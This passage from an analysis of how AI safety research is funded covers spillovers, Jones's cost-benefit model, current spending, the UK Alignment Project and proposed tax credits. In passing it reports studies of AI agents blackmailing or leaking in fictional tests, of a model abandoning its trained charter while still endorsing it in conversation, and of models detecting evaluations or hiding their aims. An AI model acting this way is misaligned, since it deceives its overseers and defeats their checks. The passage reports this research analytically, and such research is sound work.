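Most of this evidence concerns models that answer questions. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, studied models acting as agents. A score based on two knowledge tests correlated at 0.60 with success at customer-service tasks, but at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and at only 0.08 with resisting jailbreaks. When they roughly doubled the number of models, the last two correlations changed to −0.16 and 0.34, so neither is very reliable. In *Using large language models for embodied planning introduces systematic safety risks* (2026), a study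 of models that plan a robot's actions, safety improved with model size about 45% as fast as planning ability. Most of the safety improvement came from larger models producing more plans that worked.

Wang and colleagues also found that models from different companies differed in safety even when their knowledge scores were similar. If safety methods spread quickly and were easy to use, companies with equally capable models should have roughly equally safe ones. Some companies may keep good methods to themselves, or others may not spend the money to use the published ones, but we can't tell which from the test results.

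### What the overlap means for funders

When safety research also has commercial value, as training on human feedback did, a company has a private motive to pay for it. But the company also has a motive to keep a useful method secret, because rivals could use it to win customers back. This suggests that companies will tend to fund commercially valuable findings and guard them, while publishing other findings more freely but funding too few of them. The first two views can then both be right, about different research.

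The pattern has exceptions. A company can earn a good reputation by publishing, which Delaney and Guest think helps it attract customers and staff, so it can benefit from giving a finding away. A finding with no commercial value may still embarrass the company or help somebody sue it.

Overlap also means that a subsidy for safety may speed up capability research. In Gan's model of a race between AI companies, each extra month of safety learning reduces all later danger by about 8%. Suppose a subsidised finding cuts later danger by 5% but also brings the next generation of models forward by a month. Losing that month of learning raises later danger by about 9%, and since 0.95 × 1.09 is about 1.04, the danger ends up roughly 4% higher than without the research. If the finding brought the models forward by only a week, it would still reduce danger overall. These numbers are all illustrative,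 including Gan's 8%, but the example suggests that a funder should ask how much a project would speed up capability research, not only whether it would.

### Arguments for publishing and for withholding

The online essay *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment* argues that countries should share safety research even with their rivals. Suppose the United States finds a better way to detect deceptive answers. If it keeps the method secret, its rivals go on building less safe systems, and their mistakes could hurt Americans too. If it publishes the method, its rivals' systems become safer and it keeps its lead in capability. The essay acknowledges that some methods improve both safety and capability. For these, it proposes removing the details that help capability, or accepting a small disadvantage where that isn't possible.

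The argument works well for interpretability tools, tests and monitoring methods. But training on human feedback plainly helped companies build better products, so the claim that alignment methods don't help anyone do this goes too far. The argument is also weaker for companies than for countries, because a company can lose sales by helping a rival even when both become safer.

Publication also lets outsiders repeat the work and find mistakes, which is important when a company's safety claims depend on that work. Researchers also like to publish. Zeki's researchers think DeepMind's stricter publication rules may have made it a less attractive employer, although people leave companies for many reasons, including pay.

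But some findings are dangerous to publish. Delaney and Guest think interpretability research raises few problems, but they think publishing some robustness work would show attackers how to beat the defences. A list of working jailbreaks is the obvious example. A company can often publish the general method and withhold the list, or delay publication until it has fixed the flaw. The Forum hopes to give a wider group that it trusts access to some tools that are too sensitive for general release.

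Companies have a strong case for withholding working attacks and the exact details of safeguards, and a reasonable case for withholding methods that would greatly speed up capability research. They have a very weak case for withholding findings that merely make them or a rival look bad. DeepMind's researchers said the company had held back some findings of this kind.

### What evidence would settle the question

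The most useful evidence would come from inside the companies. An independent auditor could take a random sample of a company's safety findings from two years earlier and record which ones it had published, shared, kept secret or never written up, and why. If most of the valuable findings had spread beyond the company, the public-good argument would be much stronger. If the company had kept most of them and gained customers by doing so, the view that companies have their own reasons to pay for safety research would look stronger, though everyone else would also lose more.

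Researchers outside the companies could measure how hard it is to copy safety methods. A funder could pay several teams to reproduce published methods and note the cost, the missing details and whether they needed help from the original team. It would also help to know how long rivals take to adopt a method after publication, and whether their models then become safer.

DeepMind's change to its publication rules offers another test. Stricter rules should lead a company to do more safety research if it can profit more by keeping the research private, but may lead it to do less if it does the research mainly for its reputation. Outsiders would need figures for staff or computing time to tell which has happened, because stricter rules reduce the number of papers in either case.

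Researchers could measure how much safety research overlaps with capability research by applying a safety method to one model and comparing its capabilities before and after. This avoids the main weakness of comparing different models, but it would still miss cases where a safety finding gives somebody an idea for a more capable model years later.

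## How much spending on safety research would be worthwhile

Spillovers give companies reason to fund too little safety research, but knowing this isn't enough to work out the size of the shortfall. The size matters because charities could make up a shortfall of $100 million a year, while one of $100 billion would require taxes. To measure it, we need to know what society ought to spend and what it spends now.

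### What it is worth to remove a 1 percent risk

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, by the economist Charles Jones (2025), starts with the value of about $10 million that American agencies place on a life when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. This figure is based on what people would pay to reduce a small risk of death, not on what they would accept to give up their lives. For example, if 1,000 people would each pay $10,000 to avoid a one in a thousand chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to save, on average, one of them.

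Suppose AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone. Removing that risk would be worth

$10 million × 1% = $100,000 per person

which is more than a year's GDP per person in the United States (about $85,000). If the danger lies somewhere in the next twenty years, people could spread the payment over that time at $5,000 a year, or between 5 and 6 percent of GDP. The sum counts only people who are alive now and gives no weight to future generations.

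Jones compares this with Covid-19. The disease had a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%, and Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP in 2020 as they stayed at home and closed businesses. Many AI experts think the risk from AI is at least as large. Jones admits that the pandemic was short and that few people think 4% was the ideal amount. Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, raises a more serious doubt in a set of slides titled *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"* People could count the deaths in the pandemic and knew what their precautions cost, whereas the danger from AI is more speculative and it is less clear what the spending would achieve.

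The $100,000 is also the most that people should pay to remove the whole risk. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) uses a similar method and gets a similarly large number. It finds that giving up at least 10% of consumption every year would be worthwhile even at the low risk estimates of Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who doubts the danger. But it assumes that the payment makes a good outcome certain, which no research programme can guarantee.

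### Jones's model

Jones's full model allows for spending that removes only part of the risk:

remaining risk = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀(1 − ξ)ⁿ

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending could ever remove, and n is total spending, measured in years of GDP. The effectiveness of spending, ξ, is the fraction of the removable risk that spending one year's GDP would eliminate. Jones's baseline sets δ₀ at 1% and both φ and ξ at 0.5. Spending one year's GDP then cuts the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and spending a second cuts it to 0.625%, so returns diminish.

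In the baseline, the danger comes after ten years. By then, a typical person who is 40 today has about 30 years left instead of 40, which lowers the value of the life saved from $10 million to $7.5 million. Jones also discounts the future by 1% a year. Together these adjustments reduce the value of a life from 180 times a year's consumption to about 120 times. A higher discount rate would reduce it further and make precautions less worthwhile.

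The table gives the best level of spending in the baseline and when Jones changes one number at a time.

| Case | Best spending, share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk, not 50% | 7.2% |
| Danger comes after 5 years | 16.9% |
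| Danger comes after 20 years | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5% |

Jones then drew 10 million random combinations of values, with the initial risk ranging from 0 to 2% and the removable share from none to all. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the draws and zero in 33%, mostly where the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. When Jones counted one future generation, spending of at least 1% was worthwhile in 84% of the draws. These results depend on the ranges Jones chose, so the 65% is not the probability that such spending is worthwhile.

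### Ten years of spending at the price of one

The baseline result, spending 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, conflicts with Jones's simpler calculation that removing all of the removable risk is worth about 60% of one year's GDP. The spending would total 158% of one year's GDP and remove only two-thirds of that risk, so people would pay about four times what the reduction is worth.

The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The model values lives in years of consumption, but it counts only one year's cost for spending that lasts ten years. If we count all ten years, the first dollar spent against a 1% risk buys about 42 cents' worth of safety, and the best level of spending in the baseline is zero. The 15.8% result then corresponds to a risk of 10%. The finding that at least 1% of GDP is justified in most scenarios therefore looks too strong for risks of 2% or less.

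A 10% risk isn't an outlandish assumption. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. Someone who accepts those figures can defend very large spending. But Lashkari warns that the wording of such questions can bias the answers, and quotes critics who think the survey took the existential-risk point of view for granted.

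### How much risk a dollar removes

Nobody has measured ξ, and its definition makes it hard even to guess. A year of American GDP is about $28 trillion, thousands of times what anyone has spent on AI safety. In the baseline, the first $1 billion would reduce the risk by about one in eight million. Real funders would presumably begin with the best projects, so the first few billion dollars could achieve much more than the baseline implies. The money could also achieve nothing if the research failed or AI companies ignored it.

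Jones also offers a shortcut that avoids ξ. The amount each person should pay is the $100,000 value of removing the risk, multiplied by the percentage fall in risk when spending rises by 1%. Jones thinks this fall is plausibly at least 0.01%, which gives

0.01 × $100,000 = $1,000 per person

Over ten years, that is $100 per person a year, or about $33 billion a year for the United States. Lashkari's slide marks the step that uses 0.01 with two question marks. A true value of 0.001 would lower the answer to $3.3 billion a year, and 0.1 would raise it to $330 billion. The same uncertainty affects proposals to limit the speed of AI development. Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) describes the productivity of safety research as a number "that nobody knows".

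Uncertainty doesn't clearly favour spending less. Lashkari suggests that people may dislike unknown odds and prefer to plan for the worst plausible case, which would usually justify more precaution. Lashkari also questions whether we can separate safety spending from the pace of AI development, since most proposals to reduce the risk would affect both. If slowing development would remove the same risk at a lower cost, less spending on research would be worthwhile. For comparison, the United States spends about 0.6% to 1.2% of GDP on limiting climate change, where the trends are more predictable and the harms more concrete.

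### A package of precautions

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley ask whether a particular package of American measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters would pass an ordinary cost-benefit test, rather than what the ideal total would be. They expect the package to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the risk of a global catastrophe (an event that kills at least 5 billion people) in that time by at least 0.1 percentage points.

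Their calculation goes as follows:

1. A catastrophe on that scale would kill at least five in nine people, so the package lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 percentage points.
2. Across 330 million Americans, this saves 181,500 lives on average.
3. At $7 million a life, the lowest value that the Department of Transportation uses, the lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
4. If the benefit comes only after ten years and the government discounts it at 7% a year, it is worth $646 billion today.

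The package's benefits exceed its costs even with these cautious values. Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the fall in risk, which would make the benefit more than five times the cost. Americans alive today would gain about 80% of the years of life saved, so the argument doesn't depend on concern for distant generations.

This supports AI safety research less directly than it may seem to, because most of the money would go to preventing pandemics. Shulman and Thornley allow at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance, and they don't say how much of the 0.1 points comes from that part. They justify the 0.1 points by asking readers to imagine many possible worlds like ours and judge whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in one of every thousand. That seems a modest claim for the whole package, but it is still a judgement.

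If cutting the risk by 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion, as estimated above, then $10 billion of AI safety spending pays for itself if it cuts the risk by about one in 65,000. For someone who thinks AI has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe this decade, the spending would need to remove only about 1/650 of that risk. For someone who puts the chance at one in a million, the spending would not be worthwhile even if it eliminated the risk entirely.

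### What the world spends now

The donors listed in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, an online digest for grant seekers, gave roughly $550 million in 2025 and expect to give about $1.8 billion in 2026. Both totals are rough and count some money twice, because certain donors give through others. They include training, policy work and campaigning as well as research. Even so, giving appears to be more than tripling in a year. In 2020, the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that the world spent between $10 million and $50 million on reducing AI risk, according to *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*.

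Shulman and Thornley's figure of $10 billion for AI over ten years averages $1 billion a year. Donors alone now expect to spend more than that, so the argument supports roughly the present level of spending but doesn't establish how much more would be worthwhile.

Companies probably spend more than donors, but nobody seems to have a reliable total for companies or governments. Gan reports that Anthropic put safety at about 6% of its research compute in one week of 2026. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*. If OpenAI used half of that for research, and 6% of its research compute for safety, it would spend $1.5 billion on compute for safety research, excluding salaries. That is nearly as much as all the listed donors spend together. Both percentages are guesses when applied to OpenAI, but they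 suggest that a total for donors alone misses much of the spending.

If companies do spend on this scale, the world's total is probably several billion dollars a year. That is well below the $33 billion that Jones's shortcut gives for the United States alone, and far below $280 billion, which is about 1% of American GDP. It is also small compared with the $1 trillion that Goldman Sachs expects the world to invest in AI in 2026. Much of that investment goes into chips and buildings, so research budgets are a better comparison, but current spending looks low by that measure too. In 2024 the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and colleagues called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use, more than five times Anthropic's 6%.

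### What counts as safety spending

Suppose a company spends $1 billion on work it calls safety. It spends $600 million on training models to follow instructions, $300 million on testing and monitoring its own products, and $100 million on research into dangers that haven't yet appeared, including work on model organisms (models deliberately given harmful traits so that researchers can study them). Its safety spending is $1 billion under a broad definition that counts all of this work, but $100 million under a narrow one that counts only the last category.

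The broad figure isn't evidence against the claim that markets underfund safety research, because the company would have paid for most of that work anyway. The narrow figure leaves out work that makes people safer. A fair comparison between present spending and the $33 billion target has to use the same definition for both. If the target covers everything that reduces the risk, we should count all present spending that does so, whatever the company's motive.

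Definitions also change over time. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, an online history of the field, describes how training on human feedback became so common that it became part of mainstream machine learning. Anyone who then stopped counting it as safety research would record a fall in safety spending, even if companies were doing more of this training than ever.

Counting people has the same problem as counting dollars. A reader of *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* objected that its count included Google DeepMind but left out the safety teams at Anthropic and OpenAI. The author also had to guess what fraction of staff worked on safety at organisations that do other work.

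### Whether money is the limit

The largest AI companies could pay for far more safety research. Anthropic, for example, had $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). That is enough to fund the $10 million study thousands of times.

Compute is harder to get. Anthropic has stated that demand for its compute has historically exceeded supply, and that it gets most of its compute through multi-year commitments made well before it uses the chips. Mowshowitz puts those commitments at roughly $800 billion and expects the company to need more. Anthropic's safety researchers share chips with the teams that serve customers and build new models. A $10 million gift to Anthropic would do little to relieve the shortage, because the company already has the cash but lacks spare chips.

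Groups outside the companies are in a different position. FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, raised more than $30 million in 2025 and announced that the money would allow a significant expansion (*FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, 2026). We should expect a group to say this about its own fundraising, but it suggests that a lack of money was still limiting at least one established team.

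Experienced researchers may be scarcer than money. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, estimates that the people working to make AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight. Olson is partly criticizing how little companies spend, but having so few researchers also limits how fast the field can grow, because new researchers need experienced ones to supervise them. If funding triples while the number of researchers grows by half, spending per researcher doubles. The extra money is useful if it buys compute, but mostly wasted if groups use it to outbid one another for the same people.

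Donors have a similar difficulty choosing what to fund. The eleven funders in the digest together have about 110 staff working on AI safety, and expect to give away more than $16 million per staff member. A grantmaker with that much to give has reason to prefer a few large grants to many small ones, and may overlook a good project that needs only $50,000.

AI systems that do research could ease the shortage of researchers. Funders could then get results sooner by buying computing time instead of waiting years for students to become experts. But AI companies would use the same systems to speed up capability research. According to Mowshowitz, having AI improve AI is already the core of Anthropic's business plan. Gan's model of the period in which AI overtakes human scientists assumes that better AI eventually makes capability research ten times as fast for the same compute, but gives safety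 research no such boost. That assumption may be too gloomy, since AI agents can already run safety tests on other models. It is more plausible for research on whether models hide their aims, because people can't simply trust the answers of a model that might be hiding its own.

### The value of the next million dollars

A funder with $1 million needs to know what its money would add to the work already under way, not the ideal level of total spending. Even if the world should spend ten times as much on safety research, a grant that moves a researcher from one safety group to another may achieve nothing. A project that everyone else had overlooked could also be an excellent use of money even if total spending were about right.

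Shulman and Thornley's cautious values give a rough test for a single project. If only American lives count, the $10 million study in the running example would have to reduce the risk of a global catastrophe by one in 65 million to pay for itself, and by about one in 6.5 million to be worth the full $100 million.

Nobody can observe a change that small, so a funder has to estimate it in steps. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the study produces a test that works, and a 10% chance that an AI company then uses the test on a model it would otherwise have released unchecked. Suppose also a one in 100,000 chance that such a model would have caused a catastrophe that the test prevents. Multiplying the three gives a one in 10 million chance that the study prevents a catastrophe, which easily justifies its cost. If the third chance is really one in 10 million, the study is worth far less than it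 costs.

The catastrophe estimate is the hardest of the three to check, but it often matters less when a funder is choosing between two studies that would guard against the same kind of failure. The funder can then compare how likely each study is to work and how likely companies are to use its results. Evidence from past projects can inform both estimates.

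## Government grants and tax credits

A government that wants the $10 million study done can give researchers a grant for it or cut the taxes of a company that does it. Both are push funding, so the public pays even if the study finds nothing.

With a grant, officials choose the project. They can pick a study that no company wants, but they have to judge proposals in a field that the applicants often know better. A tax credit lets the company choose the project and reduces its tax bill by a set share of the project's cost. Officials don't have to compare proposals, but the law has to define AI safety research clearly enough for a tax inspector to tell it apart from other work.

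The two methods also bring about different studies. A 25% credit would return $2.5 million of the $10 million, leaving a company to pay $7.5 million for something worth $3 million to it. At 70% the company would break even, so it would take at least that much to make it act alone. The general rule is:

credit needed = 1 − (company's own gain ÷ cost of the study)

With the 25% credit, a company would fund a study worth $3 million to it at any cost up to $4 million, instead of $3 million. The credit would also make cooperation easier, because three companies could profitably split the remaining $7.5 million, whereas without it four would be needed. A credit at this rate therefore helps most with research that companies were already close to funding, and least with research that mainly benefits outsiders, where a grant works better.

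### The UK Alignment Project

On 30 July 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks, launched a grant fund called the Alignment Project. It began with more than £15 million, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Its first backers included Anthropic, the charitable funder Schmidt Sciences, two Canadian research bodies, and Amazon Web Services, which offered up to £5 million in computing credits. OpenAI, Microsoft and Australia's AI Safety Institute joined later, and OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about a fifth of the eventual total.

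AISI's *How to apply* describes a two-stage selection process. Applicants first sent a short proposal, and AISI judged whether it was relevant, feasible, innovative and useful in practice, and whether the team could carry it out. Each shortlisted team then spent about four weeks improving its plan and budget with an AISI researcher. A separate panel assessed the full proposals so that nobody judged a plan they had helped write.

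AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 and initially announced 60 awards, so fewer than 8% of all applicants and about 59% of those shortlisted succeeded. The first round eventually gave more than £27 million to over 60 projects, an average of roughly £450,000 each.

The Alignment Project's grant terms resemble the cost-based contracts that Arrow defended for military research. AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) explains that grants cover all eligible costs, including salaries, and that AISI normally pays each month for work already done. Researchers own their results but must let the Project use them free of charge and license them to others. Companies can apply to some of the funders, though UK subsidy rules may exclude those that have received more than £315,000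 in such aid over three years.

Much of the work would be hard to sell. The ELLIS Institute (2026), for example, is using a two-year grant to pay five researchers to study whether models can detect when they are being tested. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives to the control of AI systems, and have published a paper on this with their colleague Andrew Koh.

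AISI expected most projects to last between six months and two years, so it is too early to judge the programme by its results. One early study, *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026), received money from both the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving, a large charitable funder. It tested alignment midtraining, in which developers continue a model's basic training on documents about how it ought to behave before teaching it specific tasks. They hope the model will apply the same principles in situations it hasn't been shown.

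The researchers invented a shipping business in which a model decides which ship to send on a trading run. They first trained the model on documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of rules even when another ship would be cheaper. Then they gave it 8,192 worked examples in which following the charter and seeking profit led to the same choice. In new cases where the two conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. But when the researchers replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit, the model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation the two versions endorsed the charter about equally often, so asking them questions would not have revealed the difference.

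Baines and colleagues warn that AI companies may do this training differently, but the result is still a good example of research a government might want to fund. A company has little commercial reason to publish evidence that a prominent safety method is fragile, even though every company can use that evidence.

The UK government announced the awards in February 2026 in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* and promised a second round that summer. But AISI has since added a notice to *The Alignment Project* that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, although it expects to offer other academic grants. The notice gives no reason. One possible cause is that people who ran the Project have left. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, and two members of the team responsible for it are among the founders of Resolution, a non-profit that hopes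 to raise $100 million to $150 million initially. Resolution's announcement does not connect the departures with the change of plan.

### Other government programmes

Canada joined Britain's Alignment Project instead of building a similar programme. Its AI safety institute funded four Canadian projects at up to $165,000 a year each (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). This is an inexpensive way for a smaller country to take part. Canada benefits from AISI's reviewers while its money still goes to researchers at home, which probably makes the spending easier to defend to Canadian taxpayers than a payment into a shared fund.

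Australia also contributes to the Alignment Project, and its industry department has separately paid for research in which the Australian AI Safety Institute takes part. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) came out of this arrangement and is about debate, a proposed method in which AI systems argue against each other so that a less able judge can work out which is right. A government can start a collaboration like this without running a contest among hundreds of applicants, but it then relies heavily on its own institute to pick the right question.

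Another British funder, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), concentrates on a single approach. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes a programme called Safeguarded AI, whose teams work on subjects such as formal proofs of how a system will behave. These proofs belong to one of the possible gaps that Delaney and Guest found in the companies' published work. If the approach works, ARIA will have paid for something companies were neglecting, but if it fails, the programme will lose more than one spread over 60 projects would.

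All of these programmes are small. At recent exchange rates, £27 million is around $35 million, enough for three and a half of the $10 million studies. It is about 2% of what the donors in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* expect to give in 2026. Quinn asks in *OpenAI and Microsoft Join UK Effort to Rein In Rogue AI* whether safety investment on this scale can keep pace with the industry. It can't match company budgets, but that matters less for theory and small experiments than for work on the largest models. The White House called for similar funding a week before the British launch, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*.

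### Whether governments choose badly or slowly

Applicants to the Alignment Project had to submit their first proposals by 10 September 2025. AISI planned to give them its decisions in November but did not announce the awards until 20 February 2026, though some teams may have heard earlier. Five months is not an unusual wait for a research grant, but if a team proposes to study the newest AI models, companies may replace those models before the money arrives.

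In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving writes that bureaucratic friction at the institute has in many ways decreased, because officials who get results by doing things differently tend to get more freedom. This is a former insider's impression of an unusual institute, so we can't infer much from it about how quickly an ordinary ministry would work.

Stop-start funding may do more damage than slow funding. A researcher can plan around a five-month wait, but not around a promised round that never opens. Interruptions also weaken Arrow's case for paying researchers' costs, because the prospect of a next grant gives a team little reason to do well on this one if it doubts there will be a next grant.

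Governments may also choose badly, because officials can't know in advance which ideas will work. AISI requires a proposal to pass on all five criteria, which may count against long shots. For example, a proof that a superhuman system is safe would be very innovative but doesn't look very feasible. The best reply is that a government can be useful without choosing better than AI companies, as long as it chooses differently. Irving now thinks he underrated independent research when he worked at a company. He argues that company safety teams stay within a fairly narrow range of strategies, partly because they concentrate on work that needs deep access to the latest models, and partly because of groupthink. Nelson's view that progress comes from many competing attempts building on each other also supports spreading money over 60 teams in different fields.

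This reply is weaker if the companies influence which projects are funded. OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic all back the Alignment Project, and each funder may score applications by its own criteria. AISI's independent panel reduces the risk, but a government that wants research the companies are neglecting should probably keep control of a good part of the budget.

### Proposals for tax credits and other rewards

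In March 2025 Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, began pressing Republicans in Congress to include a tax credit for AI safety in that year's budget package (Axios, *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation*, 2025). The group's *AI Security Tax Incentive* proposes a 25% credit. To qualify, a company would have to spend more than it did the year before, publish its findings (with sensitive parts removed), and maintain a public risk-management policy. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service would run the scheme, which would expire after ten years.

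It isn't entirely clear how much the credit would pay. Haykel, in *AI Security Tax Incentives*, illustrates the group's plan with an imaginary company, Matrix, that spends $40 million on qualifying research. A quarter of that is $10 million, which Haykel describes both as a credit and as income that the company could exempt from tax. These are very different amounts of money. Suppose Matrix spent $39 million the year before, and that the federal tax rate on profits is 21%:

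| Rule | What Matrix saves in tax |
|---|---|
| 25% credit on all qualifying spending | $10 million |
| 25% credit on the increase only | $250,000 |
| Exemption for income equal to 25% of qualifying spending | $2.1 million |

Under the first rule, the government would pay $10 million for $1 million of extra research. Matrix could also gain by varying its budget. If it spent $40 million every year, it would never qualify, but if it alternated between $30 million and $50 million, it would collect $12.5 million every second year without spending more overall. A credit on only the increase wastes much less, though spending more this year still makes it harder for a company to qualify next year. Haykel adds that companies without profits could receive the credit in cash or sell it.

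The requirement to publish is sensible, but it limits which findings the credit can support. In the earlier example, a company could win $8 million of business from its rivals by keeping its $10 million study secret. It would not give that up for a credit worth $2.5 million. The credit would mostly support findings that companies don't mind giving away, which are also the ones they have least reason to pay for.

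*Racing to Safety* (Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, 2026), an article in the *SMU Law Review*, proposes a wider use of the tax system. It would give a credit for safety research and tax breaks to customers who buy secure AI products, and take back tax benefits from unsafe companies to pay for public work on AI safety. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel argue that this could make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable, which matters because the US government sees AI as a race against China. The tax scholar Narotzki, reviewing an earlier draft, notes that tax officials may lack the expertise to check claims about AI safety and that companies could move abroad to avoid penalties. The draft acknowledges both problems.

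Taking back past credits is also a weak penalty for a large accident. A company that has received $50 million in credits can lose only $50 million this way, however much damage it does. It could usually lose more under ordinary liability.

Arbel (2026) argues in *Catalytic Regulation* that the government should reward careful AI companies, since there is little support in Washington for new restrictions. Arbel suggests that rewards would also develop the safety methods that stricter rules might later require. One idea is a tax credit of, for example, 10% on each purchase from an AI service with a safety certificate. The credit would also apply to foreign models and could influence their developers, much as American tax breaks for efficient appliances led foreign manufacturers to redesign their products. However, no test can show whether a model is hiding its aims as reliably as a meter can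 show how much electricity a refrigerator uses. Arbel would start with common-sense requirements and update them once or twice a year.

Another idea is to let a company patent a safety method but require it to license the method to everyone at a modest price. In the running example, a royalty of $2 million from each of the four rivals would bring in $8 million. Together with the funder's own $3 million benefit, that would more than cover the cost without public money, and each rival would still gain $1 million. But the patent would be hard to enforce, because its owner can't easily see what methods rivals use in their training runs.

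Arbel also proposes medals and public rankings. The Baldrige Award, a federal prize for quality that carries no money, produced benefits worth about 820 times its cost by one government-commissioned estimate. Workplaces in a voluntary federal safety scheme have injury rates about 50% below their industries' averages, but companies that volunteer are probably safer to begin with, so some of that difference would exist anyway. Arbel thinks companies can't reliably fake their way up a ranking, which seems optimistic because they can train their models on the tests the ranking uses.

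### Relabelled capability work

A tax credit for safety research gives companies a reason to describe as much of their work as possible as safety research. The definition proposed by Americans for Responsible Innovation makes this easy, because its eight qualifying areas include aligning AI with human values, protecting data, and helping people and AI work together. Training models on human feedback would seem to fit the first of these, although companies already do it to improve their products.

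Arbel calls this the most serious objection to subsidies but expects little abuse. Companies already have strong incentives to invest in capability, Arbel argues, so it would be irrational for them to devise elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy, especially when doing so might damage their reputations. This argument overlooks the simplest form of abuse, which is to relabel work the company had already planned as safety research and claim the credit for it. For a company that spends $600 million a year on training models to follow instructions, a 25% credit on that work would be worth $150 million, enough to justify considerable effort to relabel it.

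When China offered large tax cuts to companies whose research spending passed a set threshold, some companies relabelled other expenses as research. The economists Zhao Chen, Zhikuo Liu, Juan Carlos Suárez Serrato and Daniel Yi Xu estimated from tax records in 2021 that relabelled expenses made up about 24% of the research spending that companies reported, though real research increased too. A tax credit for safety research would probably be easier to abuse, since a company would only have to relabel one kind of research as another. If the credit paid for capability work, it might also speed up the race to build more capable AI, which in some models makes AI less safe.

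An early version of the SMU article, *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Arbel, 2025), suggested that the IRS could require detailed records, draw on its experience with ordinary research credits and use the industry's emerging benchmarks. Records can show that a company spent money on a project, but not why. Benchmarks are a poor check because higher scores can reflect a more capable model rather than a safer one, a problem Ren and colleagues described as "safetywashing".

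A narrower definition would work better. Congress could limit the credit to a short list, such as research on model organisms, tests that outsiders may run, and replications of published safety results. But officials would have to keep revising the list as the field changed, so they would still be deciding which research deserved public money, a job the tax credit was supposed to spare them.

### Paying for research that would have happened anyway

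Ordinary research tax credits lead companies to do more research, which is why Bloom and his colleagues could use them to measure spillovers. In a 2000 review of the evidence, the economists Bronwyn Hall and John Van Reenen concluded that a dollar of credit produces about a dollar of extra research. That is a respectable result for a policy meant to increase research of every kind, but it is less encouraging when the goal is more research of a particular kind.

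The company described earlier spends $1 billion on work it calls safety, but only $100 million of that goes to dangers that haven't yet appeared. If a broad tax credit cost the government $250 million and produced $250 million of extra research, divided in the same proportions, only $25 million would go to those dangers. The government would therefore pay $10 for each extra dollar of the research that companies neglect most. A grant programme could spend the whole $250 million on that research, although it might struggle to find enough good people to do it.

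A higher rate wouldn't solve the problem. At the 70% needed to make the $10 million study break even for one company, a broad credit would cost the government $700 million on the company's existing $1 billion safety budget. Paying only for increases helps less in an industry that is growing so quickly. If the company was going to double its safety budget to $2 billion anyway, a 25% credit on the increase would cost $250 million and might not lead to any extra research.

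Arbel's main precedent is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave American companies a tax credit for testing drugs for rare diseases. Regulators approved hundreds of such drugs in the following decades. Arbel points out that drug companies, like AI companies, already had plenty of money, and argues that the credit changed what they spent it on. But the same law gave the maker of an approved drug seven years of protection from competitors selling that drug for the same disease, so the credit alone doesn't explain the approvals. Officials could also decide which diseases were rare by counting patients, and there is no similar numerical test for what counts as safety research.

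The comparison also leaves out the shortage of computing power. Arbel notes that OpenAI promised one of its safety teams 20% of the computing power it had secured at the time, but gave it only 1% to 2%. Suppose an hour on a chip costs a company $4 and would bring in $10 from customers. If the company gives that hour to its safety team, a 25% credit returns $1, only a tenth of the revenue the company gives up. The credit might still persuade a company to hire more safety researchers, but they would have trouble getting chips.

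Grants can also pay for research that would have happened without them. AISI's *Grants* describes another scheme, the Challenge Fund, which asks for research "that would not otherwise occur without this funding". The condition is sound, but applicants have a strong incentive to say they meet it, and officials can rarely check. For instance, the study by Baines and colleagues had two funders, and either might have paid for all of it if the other had declined.

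AISI is unusually well placed to find out how often public grants pay for work that others would have funded. It shortlisted 101 proposals and initially funded 60, so it could ask the other 41 teams, whose proposals its reviewers had also considered promising, what they did next. If most carried on with other funding, public grants are mainly replacing money from other funders. If most dropped the work, the grants are probably producing research that nobody else would have paid for, and the case for another round would be much stronger.

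## Prizes and advance purchase commitments

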